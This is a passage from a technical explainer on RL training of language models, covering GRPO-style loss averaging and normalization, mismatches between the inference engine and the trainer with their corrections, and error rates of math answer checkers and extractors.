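Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 43.3% of AIME 2024 problems (13 of 30). SimpleRL-Zero's model of the same size, trained with PPO code that divides by length, solved 26.7% (8 of 30). The models averaged 51.4% and 46.6% over five benchmarks, and AIME accounts for more than two-thirds of that difference. Because the two projects also used different training recipes, these scores are weak evidence about the divisions.

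*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a result that the length bias did not explain. Training models on only correct or only wrong responses hurt their performance. Since the bias favors short correct responses and long wrong ones, the researchers repeated the experiment with Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO and saw the same pattern.

### DAPO's average over tokens

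*DAPO* changes the length division but keeps the division by the standard deviation. Its loss sums the token losses of all the responses to a prompt and divides by their total number of tokens, so every token in the group has the same divisor. *DAPO* argues that under GRPO's rule, the model learns too little from each token of a good long solution and is barely penalized for long responses full of gibberish or repetition. In the paper's runs, both response length and the randomness of the policy grew in an unhealthy way.

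In the developers' ablation, the change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42. They say its main benefit was more stable training and healthier growth in response length. They added it after the gradual length penalty, which already discouraged very long responses, so there may have been less left to fix.

### Four gradients from one batch

To see how much the averaging rule matters, suppose a batch has two prompts, each with one correct response (advantage +1) and one wrong response (advantage −1). The responses to prompt A have 100 and 300 tokens, and those to prompt B have 400 and 1,200. The table shows the weight of each token in ten-thousandths. The rows use the same advantages and differ only in the averaging rule.

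| Rule | A, correct (100) | A, wrong (300) | B, correct (400) | B, wrong (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average within each response, as in GRPO | 25.0 | −8.3 | 6.3 | −2.1 |
| average over each prompt's tokens, as in DAPO | 12.5 | −12.5 | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| average over all tokens in the batch | 5.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| divide by a constant of 2,000, as in Dr. GRPO | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

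Under GRPO's rule, a token in the short correct response has 12 times the weight of a token in the long wrong one. DAPO's rule gives tokens equal weight within each prompt, but prompt A's tokens get four times the weight of prompt B's because A's responses are shorter. DAPO's rule would also still penalize each token of a wrong response less if the response were longer. If the wrong response to A grew from 300 to 3,000 tokens, the weight of every token in that group would fall from 12.5 to 1.6, including the tokens of the correct response, which would be encouraged less.

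The last two rules give gradients in the same direction for this batch and differ only in size. The difference in size changes during training as response lengths change. If responses become twice as long, averaging over the batch's tokens halves each token's weight, while dividing by a constant leaves it unchanged.

The names of these rules are confusing because they differ between papers. *DAPO* calls its rule "token-level". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) calls the same formula "prompt average" and reserves "token average" for averaging over the whole batch.

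In versions from late 2025, both TRL and verl averaged the GRPO loss over all the tokens in the batch by default and divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation. These defaults matched neither the published GRPO nor Dr. GRPO. Both libraries have settings that restore the original formula or switch to Dr. GRPO's constant, but the settings have different names in each.

Memory limits can also change the rule unintentionally. Programs often split a batch into pieces that fit on one processor and combine the gradients afterward. Suppose the code averages over the tokens in each piece, then averages the pieces. This gives the rule in the table's second row if each piece holds one prompt's responses, and the rule in the first row if each piece holds a single response. A user who switches to smaller pieces to save memory could therefore bring back GRPO's length bias. To prevent this,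 the code has to count the tokens in the whole batch before it divides.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a group depends only on the share p of correct responses. It equals √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the responses are correct. Dividing by it gives more weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. In a group of 16:

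| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response, mean subtracted | After division | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 4.1 times |

A correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 when one response in four is correct and 2.65 when one in eight is, whatever the group size. A group with 15 correct responses out of 16 has its advantages multiplied by 4.1, the same as a group with only one correct. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Normalizing over a whole batch, as PPO code often does, avoids it by using the same divisor for every question.

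The division changes what training maximizes. If p is the model's chance of solving a question, then in large groups the expected gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, training maximizes average accuracy, so raising one question from 0 to 10% is worth as much as raising another from 50 to 60%. With it, raising a question from 0 to 10% or from 90 to 100% is worth about three times as much as raising one from 50 to 60%. Both objectives increase with accuracy on each question, so a model that could solve every question would have the same optimum under either. The division matters when improving on one question lowers accuracy on another, or when training stops early.

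Gupta and Joshi mention a separate effect of difficulty, which comes from the group mean. Estimated advantages tend to be too small for hard prompts and too large for easy ones. If the model solves a question 5% of the time and samples eight responses, a correct response should have an advantage of 0.95. But its group's mean reward is at least 0.125, so its estimated advantage is at most 0.875 before any division. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' derivation, because the gradient averaged over all groups is correct up to a constant factor. That average includes the groups with no correct response, which contribute nothing to the gradient.

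### Graded rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when rewards can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose four responses earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so the best response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. One correct answer with a reward of 1 and three wrong answers with rewards of 0 would get the same advantages, even though the best response here scored only 0.01 higher than the rest. If we only subtracted the mean, the best response would get an advantage of 0.0075 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

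If the difference of 0.01 is noise in the grader, the model trains on it at full strength, as it did on the small KL penalties in the earlier example. With rewards of 0 and 1, differences this small can't occur.

*CUA-Gym* (2026), a system for training models to operate computers, turns the division off for this reason. It samples 16 responses per task and gives rewards from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress. The paper argues that such rewards already have a fixed scale, and that dividing would amplify noise in groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

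### Whether removing the divisions helps

Liu and colleagues' derivation shows that both divisions change the expected gradient, but not that the correct gradient trains a better model in a limited time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that advantage normalization changes the direction of the gradient but often helps in practice.

*Part I* tested both divisions on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On easy problems, where nearly all responses soon earned the same reward, removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and improved accuracy. The standard deviation becomes very small on these problems, so dividing by it produces very large updates. On hard problems, removing the division made little difference.

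This test is weaker evidence about GRPO than it seems, because the experiment removed the standard deviation from normalization over the whole batch. A second experiment, closer to the dispute, subtracted each group's mean and then divided by either the group's or the batch's standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's worked clearly better. It removes the difficulty bias, but it also usually makes updates smaller, because the batch's standard deviation includes the differences between questions and is therefore usually larger than a group's. *Part I* attributes the improvement to the smaller updates. If that is right, a lower learning rate might have achieved part of the improvement.

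Which rule for the length division worked better depended on the starting model. *Part I* found that DAPO's rule improved the learning speed, peak accuracy and robustness of an 8-billion-parameter base model, which had only been pretrained. GRPO's rule did better on most of the datasets for the version already trained to follow instructions and reason. The paper suggests that such a model already reasons reliably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful. Base models may also produce more of the rambling text that GRPO's rule barely penalizes, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

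Khatri and colleagues used far more computation, over 400,000 GPU-hours across the whole study. For each design choice, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its accuracy on held-out problems. They used the curve to estimate the accuracy the model would eventually reach and how efficiently it would get there. Three independent runs of their final method suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the eventual accuracy.

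They compared three averaging rules: GRPO's, DAPO's and the average over all tokens in the batch. They adopted DAPO's rule because it led to the highest eventual accuracy. This partly conflicts with *Part I*, because GRPO's rule did not perform best even though their model had already been trained on supervised reasoning examples.

Khatri and colleagues compared dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, dividing it by the batch's, and not dividing it at all. The three methods performed about equally well. The team chose the batch version because it was slightly better and had a sounder theoretical basis.

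Khatri and colleagues then combined their preferred choices into one method and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most versions reached a similar eventual accuracy and differed mainly in efficiency. They conclude that averaging and normalization affect how fast a model learns more than the accuracy it can reach.

This evidence is strong for accuracy but weaker for length. Their training setup interrupts any response whose reasoning runs too long and prompts the model to answer, which leaves less room for the runaway growth in length that Dr. GRPO is meant to prevent. Shorter responses also take less computation, so a benefit in length would show up as better efficiency, where they found most of the differences. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, who found shorter wrong answers at about the same accuracy.

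Papers still differ on whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) follows DAPO and keeps the division, with rewards that are either right or wrong, while *CUA-Gym*, which uses graded rewards, leaves it out. *λ-GRPO* (2025) criticizes the token-weighting rules of GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO as heuristics that can't adapt to the task, and proposes letting the model learn the weights instead.

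### Errors or choices

GRPO's length division is an implementation choice, because the published formula contains it and code that includes it follows the formula. The formula doesn't show whether the developers foresaw the division's effect on wrong answers. If the aim is to maximize expected reward, the division is a design mistake.

In the PPO libraries, the same division is closer to an implementation error. The 2017 PPO paper averages over sampled steps, so every step has the same divisor. Liu and colleagues' explanation suggests that programmers carried the division over from pretraining out of habit, without considering its effect. But some researchers now treat it as part of PPO, and *Part I* includes it when stating PPO's objective.

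Dividing by the standard deviation is also optional. It is defensible when rewards are 0 or 1, since a developer may want to put more weight on questions the model rarely solves. But it is much harder to justify with graded rewards, because noise in the grader can then affect the advantages as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does.

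## When the sampling engine and the trainer disagree

Even when the reward and the advantage are correct, the update can give the advantage the wrong weight. This happens in language-model training because two programs hold copies of the policy. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, and a trainer such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. The two programs give the same token different probabilities even when their model parameters are identical.

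Developers use a separate sampling engine because generating text is slow. The engine has to produce one token at a time, while the trainer has the whole response and can process its tokens in parallel. In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that, for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the vLLM engine gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the FSDP trainer gave the same tokens a probability of 0. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2026), a lecture from the same group, sampling took about 70% of the training time at this size even with the fast engine, so training without it would be much slower.

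### Why the probabilities differ

**Rounding.** Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 from left to right and rounds to BF16 after each addition, it gets 1, because 1.003 rounds down to 1 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 1.0078, because 1.006 rounds up.

The two programs add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the routines that run on the graphics processor. Even a single kernel may change its order when the batch size changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* identifies splitting the same calculation across different numbers of processors as another cause. Yao's group found that the largest gaps grew with this difference and with the length of the response.

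**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can make the sampling engine and the trainer choose different ones, and the difference affects every later layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding accounted for the many small gaps between the engine and the trainer in such a model, while routing disagreements greatly amplified the rare large ones.

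**Re-tokenized text.** Some programs turn the response into text and then tokenize it again for the trainer. The new tokens may differ from the ones the model generated. If the model wrote "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", but the tokenizer encodes it as one token, the trainer computes the probability of a token that the model never chose. More precise arithmetic can't fix this. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends passing the token IDs to the trainer instead of the text.

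The temperature and dropout errors described earlier can add to these gaps.

### A ratio with the wrong denominator

Write μ for the engine's distribution, π_old for the trainer's distribution with the same weights, and π for the current policy. The correct weight for a sampled token is

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

Standard PPO and GRPO code often recomputes the old probabilities in the trainer and uses only the first factor. It then multiplies the advantage by a ratio whose denominator comes from the trainer instead of the engine that sampled the data. This ratio equals 1 before the first update no matter how much the engines disagree, so the check on the first minibatch doesn't detect the problem.

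Without the second factor, ∇log π no longer averages to zero over the sampled tokens, which adds an extra term to the expected gradient. Li and colleagues show that this term pulls the trainer toward the engine's distribution, including its rounding errors, when the expected advantage at that point in the response is positive, and pushes it away when the expected advantage is negative. GRPO's baseline doesn't remove this effect because it is an average over complete responses to a prompt, and a response that already contains a mistake is expected to score below that average.

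Small gaps can add up over a long response. If the trainer's log-probability is higher by 0.01 at every token, the ratio for a 1,000-token sequence is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. Independent errors of that size mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.32, which changes the ratio by a factor of less than 1.4 in either direction.

Using μ as the denominator of PPO's ratio makes the mismatch use up part of the clipping range. As with dropout, clipping can then discard a token before the policy has changed. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report from the company Fireworks about a GLM-5.2 run in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exactly matching engines clipped no tokens and remained stable.

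### Correcting with a truncated ratio

Yao's group keeps PPO's usual ratio and multiplies each token's loss by the missing factor, up to a cap C:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu},\,C\right)$$

With a cap of 2, a ratio of 5 becomes 2 and a ratio of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Masking is harsher and gives the token with a ratio of 5 zero weight.

Truncation improved training for the 32-billion-parameter model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the gaps between the sampling engine and the trainer were smaller, it didn't always help but did no harm. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, truncation worked consistently and the three alternatives did not: recomputing the old probabilities without a correction, putting μ in PPO's denominator, and using the missing factor without a cap.

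The cap matters because a few huge ratios can dominate a batch. In a trained mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured, the average squared ratio works out to about 23, compared with 1 if the code leaves the ratio out. The exact correction is unbiased, but here it could make the gradient much noisier than no correction would.

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap acts mostly on unlikely tokens. If p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the ratio is

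$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

A disagreement that doubles the odds gives a ratio of 1.9 when p is 0.1, but only 1.01 when p is 0.99. The paper therefore uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the cap gets tighter as p rises. This cap had the highest average score of the methods compared on three mixture-of-experts models. However, the margin λ(1 − p) needed a minimum value. For tokens with p close to 1, it was smaller than the rounding error in the stored log-probabilities, so the code was truncating ratios because of rounding error. Without the minimum, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

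Correcting each token separately ignores that the earlier text also came from the engine. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that four GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed, including runs that made only one update per batch. They then used the ratio for the whole response. In a related analysis, Li and Liu show that this ratio gives an unbiased correction, but its variance can grow exponentially with length. For example, if independent token ratios average 1 with a variance of 0.01, the mean square of their product after 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000.

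Liu, Li and colleagues therefore truncate or mask the sequence ratio. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted a version based on the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.01 per token, the geometric mean is 1.01 regardless of length. verl can now both apply correction weights and reject whole responses, as its *Rollout Correction* guide describes.

The correction requires the trainer's old probabilities, which means an extra forward pass if the program doesn't already compute them. Qi, Liu and colleagues, whose work on precision is discussed next, estimate that this pass takes about 25% of training computation. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra pass would add a third to the gradient computation and make up a quarter of the new total.

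### Changing the precision

When training its model MiniMax-M1, MiniMax tried to reduce the mismatch directly by using 32-bit numbers in the output layer, the last calculation before the token probabilities. Yao's group made the same change in vLLM and found that it helped but left a gap. A more precise last layer can't remove rounding errors from earlier layers.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the number format throughout the model from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range, so its rounding steps are eight times smaller. In the addition example, FP16 gives about 1.0059 whichever order the numbers are added in. For whole responses, they found the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than with BF16.

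They tested the change in two libraries, verl and Oat, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should therefore be able to reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
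| GRPO with truncated token ratios | BF16 | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO with masked sequence ratios | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| policy gradient with uncapped sequence ratios | FP16 | 99% | stable |

The last row is surprising because the variance of the uncapped sequence ratio grows exponentially with length. The same arithmetic may explain it. If errors shrink in proportion to the rounding steps, a token variance of 0.01 in BF16 falls by a factor of 64 in FP16, and the mean square of the ratio after 1,000 tokens falls from 21,000 to about 1.2.

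Before training, the model scored about the same in either format, so FP16's advantage doesn't come from the model writing better answers in it. Qi, Liu and colleagues also tried keeping BF16 in the trainer and using 32-bit numbers in the engine, which made training stable but sampling nearly three times slower.

They argue that FP16 also solves a problem that correction weights do not. The weights help the trainer improve its own version of the policy, but users receive responses from the inference engine's version. On AIME 2024, the best corrected BF16 run scored 34%, compared with 39% for FP16. The corrected run also learned more slowly, which could explain part of this difference.

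The drawback of FP16 is that it can't store numbers above about 65,500. It also rounds very small gradients to zero, so training code has to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by it afterward. Common libraries do this automatically, but very large models could still exceed the upper limit. The experiments went up to 14 billion parameters for ordinary models and 30 billion for a mixture-of-experts model.

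### Matching the engines exactly

The most direct remedy is to make the sampling engine and the trainer perform the same operations in the same order. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an engine that gives exactly the same token probabilities as the trainer. This made it possible to test whether the mismatch alone causes collapse.

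With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and one update per batch, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it eventually fell to almost zero when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and to about 0.4 when the code used the engine's probabilities instead.

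The KL estimates in the recomputed run stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The estimates measured the difference between the trainer's current and old probabilities, and did not use the sampling engine's probabilities.

Exact matching requires both programs to use the same model code and kernels with a fixed order of operations, which makes them somewhat slower. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by vLLM's developers, also demonstrates exact matching with the trainer TorchTitan, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

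The VeXact experiments are the best 2026 evidence that a correction that takes less compute than exact matching can be enough. Runs that capped token ratios at 2 and rejected responses with a large total mismatch closely tracked runs that used the exact engine. The experiments used a small model without expert routing, trained on mathematics, so the result may not apply to models with expert routing. They also did not compare exact matching with FP16.

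### When the engine's weights are old

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the engine is using old weights, as it does when sampling and training run at the same time. Li and colleagues compared corrections for this problem with corrections for an engine that used 8-bit numbers. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the number puzzle, for 40 steps. In the runs with old weights, the engine kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

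| Correction | 8-bit engine | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| truncated ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| truncated ratio and centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model improved from 8.2% to 46.5% when the sampling engine used matching 16-bit precision and current weights. Centering subtracts the engine's average of ∇log π at each position in the text, which removes the pull toward or away from the engine's distribution. This corrected the 8-bit errors, but no method fully corrected for the old weights.

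Li and colleagues found that the gap from number formats stayed roughly constant during training, while the gap from old weights grew with each update. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the numerical gap depends on where training has moved the weights, and that smaller updates can suppress it. Qi, Liu and colleagues also saw the gap grow before runs collapsed. Li and colleagues deliberately used runs too short to collapse, so their result doesn't rule out growth later in training.

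## Answer checkers for mathematics

Matching the sampling engine to the trainer does not correct a wrong reward. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer checker.

### From a response to a 0 or 1

Suppose the answer key is 448/15625 and a response ends with 0.028672, which is exactly equal. Whether the response earns a reward of 1 depends on five steps, each of which can fail.

The checker first has to find the answer. Training prompts often ask for it inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical formulas, and many checkers read only the last box. These checkers give a reward of 0 to a correct answer written in an ordinary sentence. Some other checkers are designed for answers that another program has already taken out of the box, and they can reject correct answers that are still boxed. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports an audit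 in which one such checker accepted none of 19,952 correct boxed answers. If a programmer connected that checker directly to the model's output, every boxed answer would get a reward of 0.

Next, the checker strips formatting such as spaces, dollar signs and units. Math-Verify, a checking library from Hugging Face, rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` when the answer key was `\frac{1}{2}`, because of the final period.

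The third step is parsing, which turns the text into a mathematical object. This can fail if the parser doesn't support the notation. One checker in the audit raised an exception on all 2,062 pairs with an unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3.

The checker then compares the answer with the key. If the key is 448/15625, a string comparison rejects the equivalent answer 0.028672, while a numerical comparison accepts it. Symbolic algebra can also handle expressions with variables, by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. But none of these methods uses the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle, where the key is π/4 and rule-based checking rejects 45°.

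Finally, the program returns 0 or 1. If the parser crashes or the comparison times out, the answer hasn't been checked, and code that returns 0 anyway will mark a correct answer wrong. The result also depends on the answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were correct and had been marked wrong because the keys were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

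### An audit with answers that are equal by construction

Measuring how often a checker rejects correct answers normally requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Xin avoided this by having a program rewrite reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`. The rewritten answers must be correct, so a checker that rejects one has provably made an error. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1, test whether the checker accepts wrong answers.

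Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 of the answers came from existing mathematics datasets. The rest were synthetic, because those datasets contain too few sets and intervals to test them properly. Each check ran in a separate process with a five-second limit, and Xin counted crashes separately from rejections.

The audit covered four configurations. Two were settings of Math-Verify, the default one for LaTeX and one that reads only plain expressions. The third was a string normalizer derived from the DeepSeek-Math code, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of notation it is meant to handle. The last column of the table covers all the notation tested and is recalculated from the audit's failure counts.

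| Configuration | Accepted, notation it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| string normalizer | 95.2% | 87% |
| cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The extremes of the range Xin reports, 53.8% and 95.2%, come from different sets of pairs, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. On the same pairs, the string normalizer loses its lead because it rejects every rewritten set and unreduced fraction. When the synthetic answers are left out, it also scores 87.8%, below the cascade's 88.3%. The result for the plain-expression setting is weak under every way of counting.

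The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of all pairs. Neither setting is always stricter, since about 44% of pairs passed only under the LaTeX setting and about 6% passed only under the plain one. A paper that says only that it graded answers "with Math-Verify" therefore omits the setting, which can change whether an answer passes.

Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to LaTeX parsing. Xin argues that most of the failures have simpler causes. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% under its plain setting.

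These shares depend on the mix of tests, though, and half of all the pairs tested whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those pairs and 37.5% of the pairs with sets, so sets accounted for fewer failures only because far fewer pairs tested them. The setting rejected about 3% of the pairs that tested anything other than whitespace or punctuation, which still supports Xin's main point that a few lines of code to trim the ends of answers would remove most of the failures in this test. It is less clear how much those lines would help in training, because models don't produce the 43 rewrites equally often, as Xin acknowledges, and a period that ends a sentence often falls outside the box, where extraction discards it.

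### Why 10,001 passed for 10,000

Three of the four configurations rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade rejected them all when the key was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more.

The cause is the numerical comparison, which accepts an answer a for a key b if

$$|a-b| \le 0.0001\,|b|$$

The tolerance is relative, so it grows with the key. For a key of 9,999, the allowed error is 0.9999, so an answer off by one fails. For a key of 10,000, the allowed error is exactly 1. For a key of one million, any answer within 100 passes. For the key 448/15625, the allowed error is only about 0.000003, so an answer rounded to 0.0287 fails.

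Allowing some error makes sense for decimals because computers store most of them inexactly, but a count of objects is either right or wrong. Requiring exact equality when the answer key is an integer would fix this case and keep the tolerance for decimals.

The cascade's overall false positive rate on these tests was 16.0%, the share of keys that were at least 10,000. The rate would be zero on a dataset with small answers, such as AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999. Xin doesn't name a project that uses the cascade, so the result shows how a plausible design can fail but isn't evidence that any published training run had this fault.

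### Error rates on real responses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three checkers on answers written by models. They sampled problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the answer key. Two people checked 1,000 of these judgments and agreed with almost all of them. The table shows each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column covers a dataset of general science questions.

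| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 for every checker on every mathematics set, and at least 0.98 on science. The paper's summary gives an average recall of 86%, which matches only the average for verl's checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers parse LaTeX and have average recalls of 92% and 93%.

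Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving more of the hard questions, which tend to have complicated answers that can be written in many ways. In one of their examples, the key is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) and the response gives n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger number in *TinyV*. They generated four responses to each of over 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker. Two language models reviewed these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 found one mistake.

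The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, but it is often reported as something else. The abstract of *TinyV* applies it to model responses in general, and a figure in Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, presents 38% as a false negative rate. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, which can be roughly estimated from *TinyV*'s counts. Of about a million responses, some 774,000 were not in the rejected set. If nearly all of those were correct, there were about 861,000 correct responses, and the checker rejected 87,000 of them, or 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 774,000 may have had no boxed answer and because a rejected response counted as correct only if both reviewers agreed.

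The checker of Cai and colleagues has a similar rate. It reads the boxed answer and tests whether two numbers or fractions are equal. Gupta and Joshi report that it rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

So the figures disagree much less than they seem to. On ordinary mathematics problems, rule-based checkers reject roughly 5% to 15% of correct answers, and more on the hardest sets. The share of rejected responses that are correct is a different quantity, and it depends heavily on how good the model is. If a checker has a false negative rate of 10% and no false positives, then:

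| Model's true accuracy | Share of rejected responses that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 86% | 38% |
| 95% | 66% |

The checker is the same in every row. As the model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so a larger share of the zero rewards comes from the checker rejecting correct answers. Late in training, these errors could account for most of the zeros.

Xin's rejection rates, from 4.8% to 46.2%, measure how often a checker rejects rewrites from a fixed list, whether or not models ever write answers that way. This also explains why the two studies report different causes of wrong rejections. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause in real responses was natural language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Xin's rewrites follow simple rules that preserve meaning, so they can't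 cover most differences in wording.

Rejections also tend to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of eight responses to the same prompt, although part of this may reflect the prompt's difficulty. If the checker can't parse the answer key, it rejects every correct response in a GRPO group, and the group then has no gradient.

### Gains that come from the answer box

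Checkers also grade models after training, when the extraction step can make a model seem to have learned more than it has. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that the open project SimpleRL-Zoo had trained on mathematics by RLVR. Both models answered 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxed answers scored the first as wrong and the second as right.

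With that extractor, measured accuracy over all 500 questions rose by 30.6 points after training. Lyu then scored the same responses with an extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text, and the gain was 9.8 points. Lyu calls the 20.8-point difference the format gain. The model had learned to write its answers where the training reward required them.

Even 9.8 points may be too high. Lyu ran other public extractors on the same responses:

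| Extractor | Reported gain, points |
|---|---|
| reads only the last box (two programs) | 30.6 |
| Lyu's, box or stated answer | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's, box and then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals', a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found answers in the original model's responses that Lyu's extractor had missed, mostly options written out on their own line. The last extractor is poorly suited to these responses because neither prompt in the study asked for an "Answer:" line.

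Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the 22.5-point gain came from formatting. That share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

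The 82% figure holds under fairly specific conditions. All four trained models come from one research group, and Lyu pooled only comparisons with a clearly positive gain. Including the rest lowers the share to 75%. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval that includes zero, because the untrained model already used the box when asked. The effect also nearly disappears for the 7-billion-parameter models on MATH-500 and GSM8K with box-only extractors, since these models put about 96% of their readable answers in boxes both before and after training. Lyu did not recompute any published result, and the project's own evaluation used code based on the more lenient Qwen2.5-Math extractor.

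### Strict or lenient extraction

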